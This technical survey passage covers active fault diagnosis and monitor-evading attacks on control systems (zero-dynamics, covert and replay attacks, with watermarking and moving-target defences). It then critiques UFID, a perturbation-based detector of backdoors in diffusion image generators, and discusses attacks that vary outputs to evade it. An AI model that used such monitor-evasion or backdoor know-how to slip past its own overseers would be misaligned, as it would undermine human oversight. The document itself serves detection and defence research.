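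If $N_{ij}$ is zero, both models respond identically to every input, so no test input makes them easier to tell apart. An additive fault in an exactly known linear plant is one such case. If $N_{ij}$ is not zero, a large enough input separates the two models, although it may be larger than the plant can tolerate.

The optimisation is difficult because the suitable inputs lie outside a region, not inside one. In the example, 1.3 and −1.3 both work, but their average is zero, which reveals nothing. Methods for convex problems rely on the average of any two permitted solutions being permitted too. Raimondo and colleagues therefore add yes-or-no variables and solve a mixed-integer quadratic program, which can take much longer as more of these variables are added.

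The shape of the sets also affects the computing time. Nikoukhah's 1998 method used general polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces. The necessary operations become impractical above about ten dimensions, and every extra sample in the test adds dimensions. Later methods use zonotopes, which are polytopes formed by adding line segments together. A computer can store a zonotope as a centre and a list of segments, and can add two zonotopes by adding their centres and joining their lists. Ordinary zonotopes are always symmetric, so Raimondo and colleagues use an extended version that can represent any bounded convex polytope.

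An engineer can also fix the size of the test input and choose the most revealing input of that size. Khandelwal, Weiland and Khalate (2017), in *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems*, do this for devices such as piezoelectric actuators, which cannot drive and measure at the same time. The test excites the device, then the monitor records how the response dies away. For each model that might be true, they calculate the residuals that all the wrong models would produce, and they choose the input that makes the smallest of these residuals as large as possible. If this maximum is zero, no test of this kind can distinguish all the models.

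### How the noise affects the test

The methods above limit the noise at every sample. In their 2004 book, which Heirung and Mesbah summarise, Campbell and Nikoukhah instead limit the noise's total energy over the test. They call a test signal proper if no noise within the limit lets the healthy and faulty models produce the same output, and they look for the proper signal with the least energy.

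In the example, suppose that the squares of the noise values must add up to less than $0.12^2$. To hide the fault, noise would have to make up a difference of $0.2u_k$ at each sample. The cheapest way is to split it equally between the two models, with $0.1u_k$ in each. This becomes impossible when $0.01\sum u_k^2$ reaches 0.0144, so the test needs

$$\sum_k u_k^2 \geq 1.44$$

A single pulse of 1.2 meets this condition, and so does an input of 0.3 held for 16 samples. Under the earlier limit on the noise in each sample, an input of 0.3 would not guarantee detection in a test of any length, because the noise could offset the fault's effect in every sample. The timing of the input's energy does not matter in this plant because the sensor reads the state exactly. In general, some frequencies reveal a fault better than others, and for very long tests the optimal signal in this framework approaches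 a sine wave.

If the noise is Gaussian and has no limit, the output sets always overlap and no test can guarantee a diagnosis. The engineer instead minimises the probability of choosing the wrong model. For the example, if the plant is equally likely to be healthy or worn, that probability is

$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.1\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below a value. With $\sigma = 0.04$, one sample at an input of 0.3 gives an error probability of 23%. Holding the same input for 16 samples reduces it to 0.13%.

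With several possible faults, calculating this probability requires integrating over many dimensions. Blackmore and Williams (2006), as described by Heirung and Mesbah, instead minimise an upper bound that is easier to compute. In the example with 16 samples, the bound is 0.56%, about four times the true value. Heirung and Mesbah consider it an open question whether such bounds are close enough to the true probability to be a good design objective.

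Some researchers argue that a probabilistic test usually gives enough confidence with a gentler input than a guaranteed test needs. A hybrid method from 2013 aims for a high probability of diagnosis after a short time and a guaranteed diagnosis by the end of the full test.

### Changing the test as results arrive

A fixed test has to work for every noise sequence and starting state within the bounds, so it is often larger than the actual noise and starting state require. Raimondo, Braatz and Scott, in *Active Fault Diagnosis using Moving Horizon Input Design*, plan a complete separating input but apply only its first value. They then measure the output, discard models that could not have produced it, narrow down the possible states under the remaining models and plan again. If the new plan is no better, they continue with the old one, so diagnosis never takes longer than the first plan guaranteed.

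The simulation used a two-state plant with one healthy model and four faults. In two of the faults an actuator stopped working, and in each of the other two, one state stopped affecting the other. Over 10,000 random runs, replanning substantially reduced the average length and size of the test. But computing one plan took 0.52 seconds on a desktop computer, which is too slow for many machines. A faster version prepares the plans in advance and looks them up in nanoseconds. It uses a cruder estimate of the state, so its tests are longer and larger than with full replanning, but they still improve on the fixed test.

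Replanning could also make the plant unstable, because choosing each test input based on the latest measurement forms a new feedback loop around the plant. Some of the field's early researchers therefore preferred to calculate the whole test beforehand.

### Choosing the observer gain and the input together

The input size needed to guarantee an alarm after one sample depends on the observer as well as the plant. With a gain of 0.5, the input must be above 2, because earlier noise still affects the residual. With the gain of 0.9 and the threshold of 0.12 from the parity example, an input just above 1.2 is enough.

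Xu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis*, choose the gain and input together. Their observers track a set of possible states instead of a single estimate, with one observer for each model. A model is ruled out when zero lies outside its set of possible residuals. To measure how close a set is to excluding zero, they use the ratio

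$$\frac{\|c\|^2}{\|H\|_F^2}$$

where $c$ is the set's centre and $H$ is the matrix of line segments that form it. The ratio is large when the set is small and far from zero. The next output is not yet available when they choose the input, so for the joint design they compare two predictions of the state instead of using the residual itself.

Before testing the joint design, Xu and colleagues examined how much the input matters when the monitor controls only the observer gain. They took a plant with two actuators and gave each one a constant input between −0.26 and 0.26, in steps of 0.04, which made 196 combinations. At sample 29, a fault reduced both actuators to 45% of their normal gain. Some inputs revealed the fault after one step, while others took at least 42. The simulation ended at sample 71, so the slowest inputs apparently did not reveal the fault before then.

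Much of this difference comes from the size of the input. At an input of 0.26, the fault takes 0.143 off each actuator's effect, nearly three times the largest disturbance. At 0.02, it takes off 0.011, about a fifth of the largest disturbance. A severe fault can therefore remain hidden because the plant is hardly using the actuators.

Xu and colleagues tested the joint design on another two-actuator plant, in which a fault reduced one actuator to 55% of its gain. With a fixed input and a gain chosen to keep the observer stable, the monitor identified a fault in the first actuator at step 13 and one in the second at step 15. The joint design needed 5 and 2 steps, respectively, but it could use somewhat larger inputs than the fixed ones, which may explain part of the improvement. Without the stability requirement, the gain-only method found the first fault after one step. The joint design was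 faster than most of the inputs they tried, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary input can occasionally outperform it.

### The need for fault models

All these designs require a model of each fault the test should reveal. Heirung and Mesbah point out that faults are rare, so engineers seldom have enough data to build such models. A guarantee that holds for an inaccurate model may not hold for the real system.

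In the example, the required input of 1.2 applies only to an actuator that has lost 20% of its gain. For a 10% loss, the input must exceed 2.4, and for a 5% loss it must exceed 4.8. A test designed for a 20% loss is therefore not guaranteed to detect smaller losses.

Different faults can also produce similar responses to a badly chosen test. Suppose either the actuator has lost one-sixth of its gain or the plant's coefficient has fallen from 0.9 to 0.88. With a constant input of 1, the plant settles at 8.33 and the residual at −0.28 in both cases. The responses differ only at the start of the test. If the plant begins at rest, the actuator fault reduces the first output by 0.167, but the coefficient fault does not affect it because the state is still zero. An engineer who considered only the actuator fault could easily replace a working actuator when the coefficient had changed.

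The calculations also assume that the fault behaves as modeled throughout the test, but an attacker who notices the test may be able to change that behavior.

### Limiting the disruption

The test must also disturb normal operation as little as possible. Holding the input at 1.2 would eventually move the healthy example plant's state to 12. A single pulse of the same size moves it to only 1.2, and an input of −1.08 at the next sample returns it to zero. This is why most design methods minimise the size or length of the test and let the engineer set limits on the plant's state.

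These limits can make it impossible to guarantee detection. If the actuator in the example could safely accept only inputs between −1 and 1, noise of up to 0.12 at every sample could always hide the 20% loss. Heirung and Mesbah count a fault as diagnosable only if a test can reveal it without breaking the system's constraints.

Engineers can run a short test at regular intervals, or wait until the ordinary residual looks suspicious. They can also leave the feedback controller running and add the test signal to its output. For tests of limited length, this does not reduce the energy needed to guarantee detection in the worst case, but it can keep the plant closer to its normal performance during the test. Heirung and Mesbah found in 2019 that active diagnosis was not widely used in practice, and Sheikhi and colleagues still described it as underexplored in 2026.

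## Attacks that leave a control residual at zero

The Stuxnet malware attacked centrifuges at uranium enrichment plants in Iran. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues note in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that it hid the damage partly by replaying earlier sensor readings. Attacks like this led control engineers to ask which deliberate faults no monitor can detect.

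### Undetectable attacks and invariant zeros

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, gave a precise answer for linear plants. They model an attack as an unknown signal $a$ that adds to the state, to the measurements or to both:

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + B_a a_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + D_a a_k$$

The matrices $B_a$ and $D_a$ describe which channels the attacker controls. Write $y(x_0, a)$ for the output record that starts from state $x_0$ under attack $a$. The attack is undetectable if some pair of starting states gives

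$$y(x_0, a) = y(x_0', 0)$$

at every sample. The record then lies within the plant's healthy behaviour, as defined earlier, because a healthy plant that started from $x_0'$ would have produced it.

Because the plant is linear, subtracting one side from the other shows that the attack, combined with the starting state $x_0 - x_0'$, must produce zero output at all times. Motion in which the internal state changes while the output stays at zero is called the zero dynamics of the plant.

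To find such motion, look for a state and an attack that both change by a constant factor $\lambda$ at each sample, so that $x_k = \lambda^k\theta$ and $a_k = \lambda^k g$. Substituting these into the model gives

$$(\lambda I - A)\theta - B_a g = 0, \qquad C\theta + D_a g = 0, \qquad \theta \neq 0$$

A value of $\lambda$ that allows a solution is called an invariant zero. An attacker who controls a given set of channels has an undetectable attack exactly when the plant, with those channels as its inputs, has an invariant zero (Pasqualetti and colleagues, Theorem 4.5).

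In the one-state plant from the previous sections, $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + u_k$ with $y = x$, an attacker who controls only the actuator has no such attack, because the output is the state and a zero output means a zero state. An attacker who controls only the sensor has one, at $\lambda = 0.9$. A false reading that starts at any size and shrinks by 10% per sample looks just like the effect of a different starting state. It soon disappears, so it does little harm. An attacker who controls both channels can use any $\lambda$, including values above 1.

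A plant with two states can be vulnerable through the actuator alone. Suppose that

$$x^{(1)}_{k+1} = 0.5x^{(1)}_k + u_k, \qquad x^{(2)}_{k+1} = 0.8x^{(2)}_k + u_k, \qquad y_k = x^{(1)}_k - 0.5x^{(2)}_k$$

This plant is stable, but it has an invariant zero at 1.1. If the states are 1 and 2, the output is zero. An input of 0.6 moves them to 1.1 and 2.2, and the output stays zero. An attacker can therefore start with a tiny signal and increase it by 10% per sample. The table shows what happens when the plant starts at rest and the attack is $0.006 \times 1.1^k$.

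| Sample | First state | Second state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0096 | 0.0114 | 0.0039 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.050 | 0.0011 |
| 50 | 1.17 | 2.35 | less than 0.000001 |
| 100 | 138 | 276 | less than 0.000001 |

The output changes slightly at first because the plant did not start exactly on the hidden path. A healthy plant with a slightly different starting state would show the same change. This change fades while the attacked plant's states grow without limit. Weerakkody and colleagues show that the effect of such an attack on a Kalman filter's residual also decays to zero.

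A defender who knew the exact starting state, and had no noise, could notice that first change. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (Chen, Kar and Moura, 2015) proves that knowledge of the starting state reduces the set of undetectable attacks. Its example is a remotely controlled vehicle that must have been stationary before anyone switched it on. With full knowledge of the starting state, the only undetectable attacks are those that do not change the output at all.

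### Zero dynamics in a car

*Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (Shaaban, Fourati and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on cars that can turn by driving the wheels on each side differently. A sensor measures the yaw rate, which is how fast the car rotates about its vertical axis. An attacker who controls the turning force can make the car slide sideways without rotating. The yaw-rate sensor then reads zero, and the car's estimator may estimate that the car is moving straight ahead.

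This zero is stable, so the slide dies out. If the car measures sideways acceleration instead, the zero can be unstable, in which case the hidden motion grows. Eslami, Yu and Pirani (2026) point out in *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* that this could happen when worn rear tyres lose grip while the front ones keep theirs. With both sensors the car has no invariant zeros, so the attack is impossible without also tampering with a sensor. A well-chosen extra sensor can therefore expose attacks on the actuators alone that no calculation on the existing data could detect.

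### Why a test signal does not expose them

Injecting a test signal unknown to the attacker does not help detect these attacks. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.7 that whether undetectable attacks exist does not depend on the test signal, and that an attacker can design one without knowing the signal.

The proof uses superposition, the property that a linear plant's response to two inputs is the sum of its responses to each. Let $w$ be the test signal, and split the starting state into two parts, $x_0 = x_1 + x_2$. The output is then

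$$y(x_0, a, w) = y(x_1, a, 0) + y(x_2, 0, w)$$

With the test running, the attack is undetectable if a healthy plant under the same test could produce the same output from some other starting state. Write that state as $\bar x_1 + x_2$. The condition becomes

$$y(x_1, a, 0) + y(x_2, 0, w) = y(\bar x_1, 0, 0) + y(x_2, 0, w)$$

The response to the test appears on both sides and cancels, leaving $y(x_1, a, 0) = y(\bar x_1, 0, 0)$, the original definition without a test signal. An attacked plant responds to the test exactly as a healthy one does, which is the case $N_{ij} = 0$ from the previous section.

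The result assumes that the plant is linear, because otherwise the response to the test could depend on what the attack has done to the state. It also assumes that the attack is an added signal that stays the same whatever the test is. The test must be an added signal too, so the theorem does not cover a defender who changes the plant itself. Pasqualetti and colleagues further assume an omniscient attacker, who knows the plant's equations and its full state at every moment and has unlimited computing power. They describe the result as a worst case, and a less capable attacker may well make a mistake that a test would reveal. Someone who plants a backdoor in a neural network may know the model just as well, but the theorem does not apply there because the network is not linear.

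An attack that is undetectable in a noise-free plant remains undetectable in a noisy one, because the signal $w$ in the proof could equally be random noise. Noise helps the attacker, who can also use signals small enough to be mistaken for it.

Pasqualetti and colleagues designed undetectable attacks that destabilise a model of a power grid with three generators, and others that steal water from a reservoir in a model of a municipal supply network.

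### Replay attacks and watermarking

Secret test signals catch replay attacks. In a replay attack, the attacker records sensor readings during normal operation, then later sends the recording in place of the live readings while damaging the plant through an actuator. The attacker does not need a model of the plant.

Suppose that the one-state plant runs at a constant input and that an attacker replays its sensor. The observer has a gain of 0.5 and receives today's input, $u_k$, but the readings are responses to an earlier input, $u'_k$. Subtracting the observer's equation from the one that generated the recording gives

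$$r_{k+1} = 0.4r_k + (u'_k - u_k) + w'_k$$

where $w'_k$ is the noise at the time of the recording. With the same constant input then and now, the bracket is zero. After a brief transient the residual looks healthy, although the attacker could be adding 1 to the actuator and driving the real state up by 10.

Now suppose the defender adds a secret test signal that is randomly 0.3 or −0.3 at each sample. In a healthy plant, the test signal cancels from the residual like any other known input. During a replay, the recorded and current test signals differ by 0.6 on about half the samples. When they differ, if the previous residual was within the threshold of 0.2 and the noise is at most 0.12, the next residual is at least $0.6 - 0.08 - 0.12 = 0.4$ in size, so the alarm sounds. The chance that the two signals agree for ten samples in a row is 1 in 1,024.

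Engineers call this secret signal a physical watermark. A larger watermark makes a replay easier to detect, but it also disturbs the plant more and so makes the control worse. In the example, the test makes the state vary about four times as much as the noise does. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) designs the controller and the watermark together because of this disturbance. Weerakkody and colleagues examined the trade-off in simulations of a process with four water tanks, using watermarks that raised the control cost by up to 100%.

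An observer can detect some replays without a watermark. If the plant's ordinary input has changed since the recording, the bracketed term in the residual equation is no longer zero. This may be why a plain Luenberger observer is sometimes enough, as in the simulation in *Research on Endogenous Security Defense for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Industrial Control Systems* (2025).

Watermarking is consistent with Theorem 4.7 because a replay is not a fixed added signal. An attacker who replaces the live reading with an old one in effect adds $y_{k-T} - y_k$, where $T$ is the age of the recording. This signal contains the live output, so it changes with the test input. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, therefore class replay as a multiplicative attack, and a test input can reveal multiplicative faults too. Pasqualetti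 and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows the plant can do better than replay.

### Covert attacks

Unlike a replay, which discards the plant's real response to the test, a covert attack passes that response on to the monitor and removes only the attacker's own effect. *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) showed how an attacker can do this with a model of the plant and access to its actuators and sensors, without knowing how the controller works.

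Take the one-state plant again, with an observer gain of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2. The attacker adds 1 to the actuator at every sample and runs a private simulation of the effect:

$$s_{k+1} = 0.9s_k + 1, \qquad s_0 = 0$$

The attacker subtracts the simulated effect $s_k$ from the sensor reading before it reaches the monitor. The real state is the healthy state plus $s_k$, so the reported reading is exactly the healthy one. Because $s_k$ does not depend on the input $u_k$, the subtraction is correct for every test input, secret or not. The residual stays where it would have been without the attack, at zero if there is no noise, while the real state settles 10 units too high. Without the false sensor readings, the same actuator offset would have produced a residual of 1.67.

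Suppose instead that the attacker believes the plant's coefficient is 0.88. The simulation then settles at 8.33 instead of 10, and the reported reading settles 1.67 too high. This error affects the observer as a sensor bias would, shifting its estimate by five-sixths of the error, so the residual settles at 0.28 and the alarm sounds. Without noise, the residual first crosses the threshold at sample 12, when the real state is already 7.2 units too high. With uniform noise of up to 0.12, the alarm would sound on about four samples in five once the residual has settled.

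The test input does not contribute to this detection either. The residual comes from the attacker's modelling error acting on the attacker's own signal, so an attacker could reduce it by injecting a smaller signal. An offset of 0.7 would keep the noise-free residual just below the threshold and still move the state by 7 units, although noise would trigger the alarm on nearly half of the samples.

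Smith is more optimistic about the attacker's chances, suggesting that the model need only be accurate to within the errors the controller was designed to tolerate. That may be enough to keep the plant under control, but the example shows that a tightly set residual monitor can detect a smaller error. In Smith's simulation of two irrigation canals, the attacker lowered the water in one canal by 10 centimetres while the controller still received the expected level. The largest discrepancy in the reported readings was 3 centimetres in the other canal and lasted ten minutes, which Smith considered too small to notice among ordinary disturbances.

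*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) classifies attacks by what the attacker knows, can read and can alter. The table compares the three attacks on a linear plant using similar criteria.

| Attack | Model of the plant | Channels the attacker alters | Effect of a secret test signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Not needed | Sensors, plus an actuator to cause damage | Reveals the attack |
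| Zero dynamics | Needed | Actuators | None |
| Covert | Needed | Actuators and sensors | None |

### Keeping the model secret

Hiding the test signal works against an attacker who cannot reproduce the plant's response. If the attacker has an accurate model of the plant, the defender has to hide something about the plant itself. A moving-target defence does this by changing the plant's dynamics in a sequence known only to the defender.

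Suppose the defender could switch the coefficient of the one-state plant at random between 0.85 and 0.95 at each sample and give the observer the same sequence. A covert attacker who knew only the average, 0.9, would be off by 0.05 at every sample. As the simulated effect approached 10, each error would raise or lower the residual by almost 0.5. If the defender also adjusted the gain so that the residual still shrank to 0.4 of its size per sample, the alarm would sound by sample 17, even if all the noise favoured the attacker.

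Few real plants allow such changes to their main dynamics. Weerakkody and colleagues instead attach extra states to the plant, which have their own sensors and randomly changing dynamics. The original states influence the extra ones, so an attack on the plant also disturbs the extra readings in a way the attacker cannot predict. The defender generates the changes using a random number generator with a secret seed.

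The test used the four-tank process with four extra states and two extra sensors. The attacker added a constant voltage to the pumps and tried to subtract its effect from all the readings. An attacker who knew the exact sequence of changes could shift the water levels significantly and remain perfectly hidden, but one who knew only their statistical distribution was easy to detect. The defence therefore depends on keeping the seed secret.

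The changes also have to continue. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on Control Systems using a Moving Target Approach* (2017) warns that the longer the dynamics stay the same, the more easily an attacker can work them out from data. It suggests variable resistors or capacitors as one way to vary the dynamics. *A Moving Target Defense for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) adds a nonlinear version designed to reveal as little as possible about the changing parameters.

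Eslami and Khorasani (2025), in *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication*, consider an attacker who knows everything about the plant and the defence. They add an auxiliary system that receives the same actuator signal as the plant and is designed to have no zero dynamics. An attack that is invisible in the plant's output therefore shows in the auxiliary system's output, so the attacker must falsify that output too to stay hidden.

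The defence then relies on timing. The auxiliary system uses each value it sends to calculate when to send the next one, and the control centre repeats the calculation with the value it receives. If the attacker has altered the value, the next message arrives at an unexpected time. This depends on Eslami and Khorasani's assumption that the attacker adds a signal to the messages in transit. Their model does not cover an attacker who could also hold messages back and release them on schedule.

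### Nonlinear plants

In a nonlinear plant, superposition fails and a test signal can become useful again. Suppose the actuator in the one-state plant can deliver at most 1.5. In normal operation the input is 0.3, and a covert attacker adds 1. The total of 1.3 is within the limit, so the attack is invisible. If the defender raises the input to 1.0 as a test, the total should be 2.0, but the actuator delivers only 1.5. The attacker still subtracts the effect of a full 1, so the missing 0.5 appears in the residual and is too large to be mistaken for noise. A healthy plant would pass the same test because an input of 1.0 is within the limit.

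An attacker who knew the saturation limit and could read the input could correct for it. Eslami and colleagues similarly conclude that a covert attack on a car can stay hidden despite saturation if the attacker knows the limits. Saturation is more damaging to a zero-dynamics attack, which needs an ever-larger input when the zero is unstable. In the two-state example, the attack signal would reach 83 by sample 100. Once the actuator clips the signal, the attack shows up in the residual and stops growing.

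Eslami and colleagues also tested a covert attack on a detailed car simulator, in which the attacker used a simple linear model. The readings that reached the controller were close to normal but not identical. A monitor could detect the attack only if its threshold were below that small difference, and the researchers did not test one.

An attacker does not always need an exact model. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (Behnia, Talebi and Abdollahi, 2025) considers an attack on nonlinear plants that works with an approximate model. The attack keeps the change in the output below a level the attacker chooses until the hidden states reach the attacker's target.

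Their detector compares inputs instead of outputs. It feeds the plant's measured output to a model of the plant and its controller, then compares the input that the model's controller produces with the input that reaches the plant. Under certain conditions on the plant and controller, the difference tends to the attack signal, which is zero when there is no attack. The method requires a trustworthy measurement of the input after the attacker has altered it. In a linear plant, that measurement would act as an extra sensor on the attack, and an attacker limited to the actuators could no longer keep every output at zero.

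## Perturbing the prompt or the noise and comparing the images

A defender with only black-box access can still apply a test input by changing the request slightly, generating again and comparing the pictures.

Researchers first used input perturbation to detect backdoors in image classifiers. STRIP, published in 2019, blends other pictures into the input and checks how much the predicted label varies. Blending often changes the label of a clean image, but a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's label. SCALE-UP, from 2023, multiplies the pixel values and flags an input as suspicious if its label stays the same.

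In both methods, a response that is too small is a sign of a trigger. The worn actuator in the earlier example also responded too weakly, but in that case the observer's model supplied the correct response. (This parallel is an interpretation and does not appear in the backdoor papers.) A classifier returns a label, which either changes or does not, but an image generator returns a picture, so the defender also needs a way to measure how much two pictures differ.

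### How UFID works

UFID, the detector built by Guan and colleagues, handles models with and without prompts. Without a prompt, the input is the starting noise $x_T$. UFID makes four copies and adds a little fresh Gaussian noise $\epsilon_j$ to each:

$$x_T^{(j)} = x_T + 0.01\,\epsilon_j$$

UFID can't add Gaussian noise to a sentence, so for text-to-image models it appends a random phrase to each copy of the prompt. It draws these from a pool of unrelated phrases, such as "Iron Man" and "Kitchen Dish Washer". The model then generates five images, one from the original prompt and one from each copy.

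Next, a separate network turns each image into a vector $v_i$. The default is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the score is the mean over all pairs of the $n$ images:

$$S = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|}$$

The formula in the paper leaves out the factor of 2, so it would give half the mean similarity. Guan and colleagues presumably compute the full mean, because their threshold is an ordinary mean similarity.

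The defender sets the threshold by generating one image from each of 20 clean inputs, calculating each image's average similarity to the other 19, and taking the largest average. If an input scores above the threshold, UFID rejects it. Otherwise, UFID returns the image made from the original input and discards the other four.

### An example with four images

Suppose UFID uses three copies instead of four, which gives four images and six pairs. The table shows invented similarities for a clean prompt, a backdoor that always produces one picture, and a backdoor that replaces dogs with cats.

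| Pair | Clean prompt | Fixed picture | Dog replaced by cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| **Mean** | **0.79** | **0.94** | **0.78** |

With a threshold of 0.85, UFID flags the fixed picture and passes the other two. A threshold low enough to flag the cats would also flag the clean prompt, which has a higher score.

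The way UFID sets its threshold could also cause false alarms, because the 20 validation images come from 20 different prompts, while the images in a test batch all come from variations on one prompt. If the validation prompts described unrelated scenes, their images might have average similarities of at most 0.70, and UFID would reject the clean prompt in the table. The problem should be smaller when every prompt describes the same kind of thing, such as a face.

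### The causal argument

Guan and colleagues justify UFID with a causal diagram. In clean generation, the input causes the image. In a backdoor attack, the attacker influences both the input, by adding the trigger, and the image, by training the model to produce the target when the trigger is present. The attack is therefore a confounder, or common cause, and it creates a second path between input and image. Guan and colleagues argue that this second path mostly determines the image and that the rest of the input has little effect.

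A small perturbation should then leave the target in place. If $\delta$ is a trigger in the starting noise, the perturbed input is

$$(x_T + \delta) + 0.01\,\epsilon = (x_T + 0.01\,\epsilon) + \delta$$

which is the same trigger on slightly different clean noise. The model should respond as it would to any other triggered input.

The diagram shows why the trigger affects the image, but it does not show that the rest of the input hardly matters. The rest hardly matters when a backdoor always produces the same picture. But when BadT2I replaces a dog with a cat, the prompt still determines the scene, and adding a phrase can change the image as much as it would change a clean one.

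### What the theorem assumes

The paper also offers a theorem. It treats clean images and backdoor images as two Gaussian distributions with variances $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_b$. A lemma states that if the variance of the input noise rises by a factor of $\rho^2$, the variance of the generated images falls by the same factor. The theorem then assumes that

$$\sigma_c \geq \sigma_b + \rho^2$$

and concludes that after the perturbation

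$$\sigma_c' - \sigma_b' = \frac{\sigma_c - \sigma_b}{\rho^2} \geq 1$$

The theorem's conclusion is its assumption divided by $\rho^2$, so the theorem does not explain why clean images should vary more than backdoor images, which UFID depends on. If an attacker's targets vary more than clean images do, the assumption fails and the theorem does not apply.

The theorem also does not show that perturbing the input helps. According to the lemma, the perturbation reduces the gap between the variances. The proof uses $\rho^2 = 2$, which would shrink a gap from 2 to 1. That value assumes the noise is added at full strength, but UFID multiplies the noise by 0.01, which makes $\rho^2 = 1.0001$.

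The Gaussian assumption is also unrealistic. A model trained on cats and cars produces two clusters of images, but a single Gaussian would be densest somewhere between them. Guan and colleagues leave other distributions to future work. A corollary extends the result from variances to the expected pixel-by-pixel distance between two images, but UFID compares CLIP vectors.

The theorem also covers images from independent starting noises, whereas the images in one UFID batch start from almost identical noise. It is not obvious why a 1% change in that noise should produce a very different clean image. One possible reason is that the standard sampler adds fresh noise as it runs, which over 1,000 steps removes almost all connection between the starting noise and the final image. Clean images would then differ even if UFID added no noise. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, the same 1% change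 would probably alter a clean image much less, and UFID might need a larger perturbation.

### Results in the original paper

For models without prompts, Guan and colleagues tested UFID against two attacks, TrojDiff and BadDiffusion, which hide a trigger image in the starting noise. The models generated either small pictures of animals and vehicles or pictures of faces. UFID's AUROC was between 96% and 100%. The lowest AUROC on each dataset came when TrojDiff's target was a whole class from the training data, such as horses. This fits how UFID works, since pictures of different horses are less alike than copies of one cartoon.

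Text-to-image models were harder. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on captioned faces and on captioned Pokémon pictures, then planted the backdoors.

| Attack | Faces | Pokémon |
|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, one fixed picture | 96% | 94% |
| Rickrolling, hidden prompt | 90% | 91% |
| Rickrolling, added style | 87% | 87% |
| Personalization | 82% | 81% |

Personalization uses three to five mismatched pictures to teach the model a false meaning for a word. In this test, the trigger word for a dog produced images of cat toys.

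For models that take prompts, detection depends heavily on the choice of image encoder. When Guan and colleagues replaced CLIP with a network trained to classify everyday objects, the AUROC on Pokémon fell from 94% to 64% for VillanDiffusion and from 91% to 66% for Rickrolling. The same network worked almost perfectly on the models without prompts, so a defender who chose an encoder by testing it on those models could easily pick the wrong one for Stable Diffusion.

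UFID generates five images for every request, one from the original input and four from perturbed copies. Using more than four copies brought little improvement. The model can generate all five images as one batch, and Guan and colleagues report that this added only slightly to the waiting time on Stable Diffusion with 25 denoising steps. The total computation is still about five times as large. If one prompt in 10,000 carried a trigger, a service would generate about 40,000 extra images for each triggered prompt it received.

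More validation images made the results steadier, but a very large number made them slightly worse, which Guan and colleagues attribute to noise in the data. Another possible reason is that the threshold is a maximum over those images, so adding more can raise it, and a higher threshold misses more triggers.

### An attacker who varies the pictures

Guan and colleagues also tested UFID against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker used TrojDiff with a picture of Mickey Mouse as the target. To make the outputs more varied, the attacker trained the model to respond to the trigger sometimes with that picture and sometimes with ordinary images.

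UFID's performance declined as the share of ordinary images rose. But the average squared error between the triggered images and the Mickey Mouse picture also jumped above 0.15, a level at which the images no longer resembled the target. Guan and colleagues conclude that evading UFID ruins the attack.

How much a backdoor's images can vary depends on the attacker's target. An attacker who wants one exact picture needs the same image every time, but an attacker who wants any picture of a cat, or any picture in a certain style, can vary everything else. BadT2I already does this, though it was not designed to evade UFID. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID's scores for BadT2I's object swaps are hard to tell apart from its scores for clean prompts.

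Their remedy adds a second score, which rises when the image matches the prompt poorly, as measured by CLIP. For example, a picture of a bicycle is a poor match for a motorbike prompt. With 100 prompts for each type of BadT2I backdoor, the combined score reached an AUROC of 94% for object swaps, 90% for added patches and 86% for changed styles.

The second score compares the output with the request, so it does not depend on the perturbation. It may be less reliable than these figures suggest. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of match on its own. On its BadT2I models, clean prompts averaged 0.321. Object swaps reduced this to 0.305, but styles left it at 0.319 and patches at 0.320, because a small patch in the corner hardly changes how well a picture fits its caption.

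### When the score points the wrong way

In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, published in April 2026, Li and colleagues retested UFID on Stable Diffusion v1.4. UFID's AUROC was 99.9% against VillanDiffusion, but only 49.0% (close to chance) against EvilEdit, 37.4% against Rickrolling and 28.7% against BadT2I.

A score below 50% means that triggered prompts tended to produce more varied batches than clean prompts, which is the reverse of the theorem's assumption. If both sets of scores followed bell curves with the same spread, 28.7% would put the average triggered batch about 0.8 standard deviations below the average clean one. For Rickrolling, the difference would be about 0.45.

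Li and colleagues do not explain the reversal. One possible cause is a backdoor that works on only some of the images in a batch. Suppose that two of the five images show the attacker's target and three follow the prompt. The two target images might have a similarity of 0.94 and the three normal ones an average of 0.79, as in the earlier example. If a target image and a normal image have a similarity of 0.55, the mean over all ten pairs is

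$$\frac{1(0.94) + 3(0.79) + 6(0.55)}{10} = 0.66$$

Although the matching pairs are as similar as before, this score is well below the clean score of 0.79, so the partly successful backdoor looks less suspicious than no backdoor.

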